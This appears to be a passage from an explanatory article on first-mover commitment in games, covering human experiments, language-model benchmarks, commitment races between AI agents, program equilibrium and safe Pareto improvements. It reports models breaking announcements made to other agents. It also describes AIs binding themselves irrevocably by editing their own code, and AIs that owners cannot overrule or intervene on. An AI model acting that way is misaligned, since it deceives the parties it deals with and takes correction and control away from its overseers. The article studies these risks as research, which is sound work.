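The success of these leaders is consistent with the duopoly experiments, because defiance here costs a follower far more relative to the harm it does the leader. A follower who refuses to give way drops from 2.40 marks to 0.80, and the leader loses 3.20, twice as much as the follower. In the duopoly, when a follower answers 12 units with 8, the leader loses six times as much as the follower. The experimenters also chose payoffs that were unequal in every outcome, so followers had no even split to insist on. According to Hildenbrand, when Werner Güth and others (2006) ran a noisy game with 20 possible outputs, the results largely resembled those of the ordinary duopoly experiments.

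In *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller found that the leaders' success depended on how reliable the followers' information was. Knowing only that the leader had moved first was not enough to make followers adapt.

Moving first can also be a disadvantage. In *Competing for market shares* (Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke, 2019), pairs of students divided a prize of 144 in proportion to what each invested. In theory, each invests 36 and earns 36 whatever the order of moves, so the value of commitment and the first-mover advantage should be zero. The average results matched theory when students chose simultaneously, but when they chose in sequence, the first mover earned considerably less than the second. First movers most often invested less than 36, apparently to invite the second mover to keep spending low too, but second movers typically invested more than the first mover and took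 the larger share. First movers also did not gain their predicted advantage in an experiment on contributions to a public good, reported in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009).

### Language models in neighbouring games

To test a Stackelberg game on language models, an experimenter must have one model make a binding commitment and show it to a second model, which then chooses its action. Three studies from 2026 come close to this design in different ways.

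*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoffs of one of six simple games, including 379 games of Chicken. Each of 15 models recommended an action to both sides, which chose simultaneously and without communicating. The paper reports that both sides cooperated in 77 percent of Chicken cases, compared with 47 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. However, the Chicken figure is the share of cases in which the pair reached the highest possible total payoff, and in a third of the Chicken scenarios they can also reach that total when only one side yields.

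Individual models also varied widely around the average, from 36 percent for Qwen3 8B to 92 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Stating the payoffs as numbers made the models less cooperative, lowering the share of best joint outcomes across Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma by 10.6 percentage points. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

When both sides choose simultaneously, neither side's choice can influence the other's, so neither is making a Stackelberg move. The 77 percent measures how cautious the models are when they don't know what the other side will do. A model that yields under that uncertainty would presumably also yield to a rival that had visibly committed, but the benchmark does not test this.

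In an additional experiment, Cobben and colleagues told six models in their prompts that the two sides had a binding agreement. In Chicken, models told that the other party would swerve often went straight, and mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent. Non-binding messages raised them to 26 percent. Going straight is the best response to someone who is certain to swerve, so in this respect the models behaved more like the followers in the theory than the students did. But they were responding to a promise to yield, whereas a Stackelberg leader in Chicken would commit to going straight. The agreement was also binding only in the wording of the prompt, since both models could still go straight.

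In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied non-binding announcements. Groups of five models played ten rounds of six games, none of them Chicken. In each round, every model wrote a private plan and announced an action to the others in turn. After reading all the announcements, each model freely chose its actual action. The paper calls a departure from the announcement a broken commitment, but the announcements were not commitments in the sense of irrevocable choices.

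How often models did what they had announced depended heavily on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 96.7 percent of the time in this game, but only 15.3 percent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcement in the second game. Where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90 percent of the departures already appeared in their private plans. These plans are also text that a model generates, and they may not reflect what determined its choice.

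The models also differed in how they responded to one another's announcements. Llama-4-Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. A single Llama model among four GPT models earned 0.82 per round on average, compared with 2.37 for each GPT model. When it announced last, after reading all the others' announcements, it earned only 0.23. A non-binding announcement can therefore influence some models as a commitment would, but a leader would need something stronger to influence GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

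As Cobben and colleagues describe it, *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) compares binding contracts with repeated play, reputation and a mediator in four social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives work against the common good. It can be used to find out which of these arrangements helps models cooperate. However, a contract to cooperate solves a different problem from a commitment that one side makes alone to gain at the other's expense. According to Shi and colleagues, *CoopEval* measures whether cooperation lasts, not whether models do what they said they would.

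None of the three studies therefore measures what a model gains by committing first, or how often two models would both try to. Experimenters could measure both with a slightly modified version of Hamilton and Slutsky's game. Two models would each commit to 12 units or wait, and software would enforce the commitments. Experimenters could then compare how often both models commit with the 3 percent expected in the mixed equilibrium and with the students' none in 200.

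## Commitment races between AI agents

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI agents may rush to bind themselves before their rivals do, and that this could end badly for all of them. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". People had discussed the problem online since 2009. Stackelberg had already asked what happens when both sides want to lead, but the agents in Kokotajlo's argument can bind themselves more firmly than a firm can.

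### How a race could start

Kokotajlo's agents choose their actions purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse, even if the other side made the threat only because it expected the agent to give in. It also threatens others when it expects them to give in. The follower in the duopoly is an agent of this kind. It produces 6 units when the leader produces 12, and it does not punish the leader for the 28 in profit it has lost. Concern for reputation can make an agent resist, since giving in once invites more threats, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is enough when the stakes are high.

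Whoever commits first can steer the others, so every agent has a reason to commit early. "First" here depends on how much an agent knows about its rival when it binds itself, not on clock time. If a firm works out by reasoning alone that its rival will commit to 12, it is already in the follower's position, even if the rival has not yet acted. Thinking about the rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, but it also helps the agent avoid foolish commitments, so each agent has to weigh the two effects. An agent that hurries keeps the whole advantage of being early, while the others share the harm if its commitment turns out badly. Kokotajlo concludes that agents will commit sooner than would be best for them as a group.

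If agents make commitments without knowing about each other, those commitments may be incompatible. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When the two AIs meet years later, they end up at war.

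The two standards can differ widely. Suppose A and B share 100 units of a resource, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the resource in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 117, and each sees the other as the bully.

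Stackelberg's model assigns one player the role of follower, but nobody assigns roles in a commitment race, so both agents may bind themselves before either learns or predicts what the other has done. If both do, neither is a follower, and the theorem that a leader never loses by committing does not apply. Agents also don't have a reason to race in every game. Firms that compete on price, for example, would rather follow.

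Kokotajlo thinks the danger is greater for AIs than for people, who can rarely bind themselves for life. An AI might do so by changing its own code, and might find it easier to prove that it had. Some AIs would also be hard to retaliate against. He argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing disaster, though he does not claim that disaster is the likely result.

### Commitment in research on cooperative AI

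Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems usually start from the opposite problem, that agents fail to reach good outcomes because they cannot commit. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) distinguish commitments that one agent can make alone from those that need several agents' consent. They also distinguish unconditional commitments from conditional ones, whose content depends on what others do.

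In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains from committing to cooperate only if the commitment is conditional. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. If one player promises to cooperate whatever happens, the other defects and takes 1.5. If it binds itself to cooperate only if the other does, the other earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. In the duopoly, by contrast, the unconditional commitment is the profitable one. Dafoe and colleagues think that unconditional commitments by a single agent may be the easiest to make, because the agent needs only some way to change its own options or incentives. Agents may therefore be able to make the commitments that start races before they can make the ones that support cooperation.

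Later work treats the ability to commit as both useful and dangerous. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible "arms race" in the commitments that different companies' assistants can make. An assistant that commits credibly is more likely to get its user a good outcome, potentially at other people's expense. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) say that commitment power generally helps whoever has it, but that incompatible commitments can cause conflict. They also note an incentive to delegate decisions to AI systems in situations where humans cannot intervene. Schelling's buyer gained by sending an agent whose instructions nobody could change in time, and an AI that its owner cannot overrule offers the same advantage. This danger arises as soon as people can gain in a negotiation by giving up control, even without superintelligence.

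How often such commitments would collide depends partly on the agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that training AIs in competition could favour aggression and vengefulness. They also expect many agents to run on a few similar models. Two copies of one model, given the same information, would tend to make the same choice. In the commit-or-wait game, each would then earn 0 if they commit or 64 if they wait. An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself should therefore wait, but this reasoning does not help an agent facing a different model.

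### Refusing to reward whoever commits first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo that races occur only among agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one is committed to demanding $6. The other, who considers $5 fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and committing earlier would not have helped.

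A follower in the duopoly could apply this rule at very little cost. If it answers the leader's 12 units with 6⅔ instead of 6, its own profit falls only from 36 to about 35.6, while the leader's falls from 72 to 64, the same as in simultaneous play. Students in the follower's role often gave up far more than this to punish leaders.

The rule deters only a leader that takes it into account before committing. It is itself a commitment, because once the leader has produced 12, the follower would earn slightly more by giving way. Agents with different ideas of fairness could therefore still collide, like the two AIs that resolve to punish bullying. Kokotajlo agreed that a truly rational agent would probably handle such cases well, but he doubted whether the AIs people build would be rational in this sense, since the standard theories of rational choice recommend the best response.

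Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general rule for making decisions. Dai thought it just as plausible that agents would try to win the race as cleverly as they could. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not resolve a structural problem, and said he had only described properties that a solution should have.

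Another reader suggested that an agent could refuse to look at what the other agent does. In Chicken, a blindfolded driver cannot see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by doing it. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever one already believes. If two drivers put on blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they will still crash.

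### Choosing a policy before learning about others

Some people hope that advanced agents will avoid races by being "updateless". An updateless agent uses only its initial beliefs to choose a policy, which is a plan for how to respond to anything it might learn. It then follows that policy even when a different action later looks better. A rival cannot exploit such an agent simply by committing first, because the policy already determines how the agent responds.

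Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, objects that an agent's choice of policy depends on its initial beliefs. An agent that responds to its rival's action can avoid a clash but can be exploited, while one that ignores it is safe from that kind of exploitation but risks a clash. In the commit-or-wait game, committing is the better choice for a firm that puts the chance of its rival committing below 2/11. If both firms initially put that chance at 10 percent and fix their policies on that basis, both commit and earn nothing.

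Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it reacts to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem was deciding in advance which information should affect the agent's actions, and that no rule could settle this for every set of initial beliefs. Another reader proposed a compromise in which agents always act on the results of their own reasoning but stick to their policy for responding to what they observe, so they never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto doubted that all agents would adopt this restraint, because some might expect to gain by exploiting those that did.

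Soto also questions the assumption that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go player improves, it finds humans easier to beat but not copies of itself. More intelligent agents would find better ways both to coordinate and to take a larger share, and they would avoid races only if their ability to coordinate grew faster. That may happen, but neither side in this exchange gave much evidence either way.

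### The case that superintelligence would solve the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not be under much time pressure. An agent only has to commit before it learns what the other side has committed to, and it can put off learning this until it has thought carefully. It can then make a moderate demand, with a proportionate punishment if the two sides' demands overlap.

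The post illustrates this with a pie. If each side demands 49 percent, there is no conflict. If each demands 51 percent, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Each side's final share x then satisfies x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, so each keeps 47 percent. Each side therefore loses 3 points from a small misjudgement instead of losing everything. They lose much more from larger ones. By the same formula, each side keeps 20 percent if both demand 60, and nothing if both demand two thirds.

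The post's author soon found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that committed before it could have foreseen the exception. This would save the agent from some clashes without encouraging anyone to commit early, because the exception excludes any rival it might have influenced. But if agents reason this way, those that commit blindly and early win. The author still thinks the rule could stop small overlaps from escalating, a weaker claim than the one in the title.

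### Programs that read each other's code

Players can avoid the question of who commits first by making conditional commitments. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the corresponding concept, program equilibrium, in 2004, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests that AI assistants could use it to make verifiable commitments.

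In the commit-or-wait game, a firm could submit a program that waits if the rival submits an identical program and otherwise commits to 12 units. If both firms submit this program, both wait and earn 64. A firm that submits a different program faces a rival that commits, so it earns at most 36. So neither firm gains by deviating or needs to commit first.

A program that requires an exact copy is fragile because a trivial difference in the code triggers the punishment. More flexible programs can avoid this, but the firms still have to settle on an outcome. Suitable programs can sustain any average of the game's outcomes that gives each firm at least 36, including one in which firm 1 always leads. If firm 1 submits a program for that outcome and firm 2 submits one for equal profits, both may commit to 12. The firms then have a reason to race over which program to adopt.

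### Why a milder clash is not enough

Agents that cannot rule out a clash can end up worse off by agreeing to make it less destructive. Suppose the duopolists arrange to earn 50 each, instead of nothing, when both commit. If its rival commits, a firm then earns 50 by committing and 36 by waiting. If its rival waits, it earns 72 by committing and 64 by waiting. Committing is now better whatever the rival does, so both firms commit and earn 50, less than the 58.9 they could expect in the original mixed equilibrium.

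A smaller improvement in the clash payoff does even more harm. If the clash paid 30 each, a firm in the mixed equilibrium would commit with probability 4/7 instead of 2/11, and its expected profit would fall to 48. Both firms hold back partly because a clash would be costly, so an agreement has to reduce the damage without making commitment more attractive.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give the example of two countries that dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part or the full passage, and can send its navy or merely announce its claim. Claiming the full passage is always worse for a country than announcing a claim to the disputed part, so neither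 country is expected to do it. This leaves a game of Chicken over the disputed part.

The countries agree to play a "token game" instead. Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have committed in advance to let a lottery pick their real actions, with a lottery set for each possible result. Some of these lotteries include a pair of actions that neither country would choose alone, in which both claim the full passage but only one sends its navy. That pair gives the countries 8 and −1, a total of 7, compared with 5 when only one sends its navy over the disputed part.

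| Choices | Original payoffs | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the clash, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve by tossing a coin between two announcements and two navies.) Because this formula applies to every payoff, the incentives don't change. In the mixed equilibrium of either game, each country chooses its navy with probability 3/13, but its expected payoff rises from about 1.5 in the original game to 2.9 in the token game. If only the clash payoff had risen, from −10 to −4, that probability would have risen to 3/7 and the expected payoff would have fallen to about 1.1.

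The guarantee assumes that players ignore options that are always worse and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It applies only to averages, so a country may still be unlucky in the lottery. The method also needs some unused source of joint gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that a two-player game has no improvement of this kind if its expected outcomes include two different pairs of payoffs that are already efficient, meaning that no available lottery would make one player better off without hurting the other.

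The commit-or-wait table has three such outcomes, so a token game based on it alone cannot help. If the firms can also agree on their outputs, a simpler solution is for each to produce 6 units. The price is then 18 and each firm earns 72, which is what a successful leader earns and the most either firm can earn in any cell of the table. But this agreement is a cartel. Buyers pay 18 instead of 12 or 14, and a safe Pareto improvement does not protect them because they are not players in the game.

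Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done without an agreement. The firms could then promise that whenever both would have committed to 12, they will produce 8 each instead. This works only if the promise does not affect what they reveal. Otherwise it encourages both to commit, because a clash would harm them less.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player to find out how widely such methods apply.

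| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| One fixed lottery over outcomes | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game, with players destroying some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game, with payments between players | 46.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but in 71 percent of the games where they allow an improvement, only one player can gain. Random payoffs are also a poor guide to how often the method would help in real conflicts. Payments do not help in the paper's symmetric game of Chicken, where every outcome except the clash already has the same total payoff.

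For that game, the paper proposes selling a security to an outsider. If both players stand firm, they get −9 each, and every other outcome gives them 6 in total. They promise that if both stand firm in the token game, they will choose an outcome worth 6 instead and pay the outsider 24, which still leaves them with −9 each. In the mixed equilibrium each player stands firm with probability 1/6, so the security pays out with probability 1/36 and is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players share that price whatever happens, and their incentives do not change. Agents that have already raced to commit could not use the scheme, because it requires that the players make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by making it more likely that both stand firm.

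Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. This happened in about 3 percent of the random games with plain token games and 8 percent with payments. Each player could then commit to accepting only its favourite improvement, and if they fail to agree, they play the original game.
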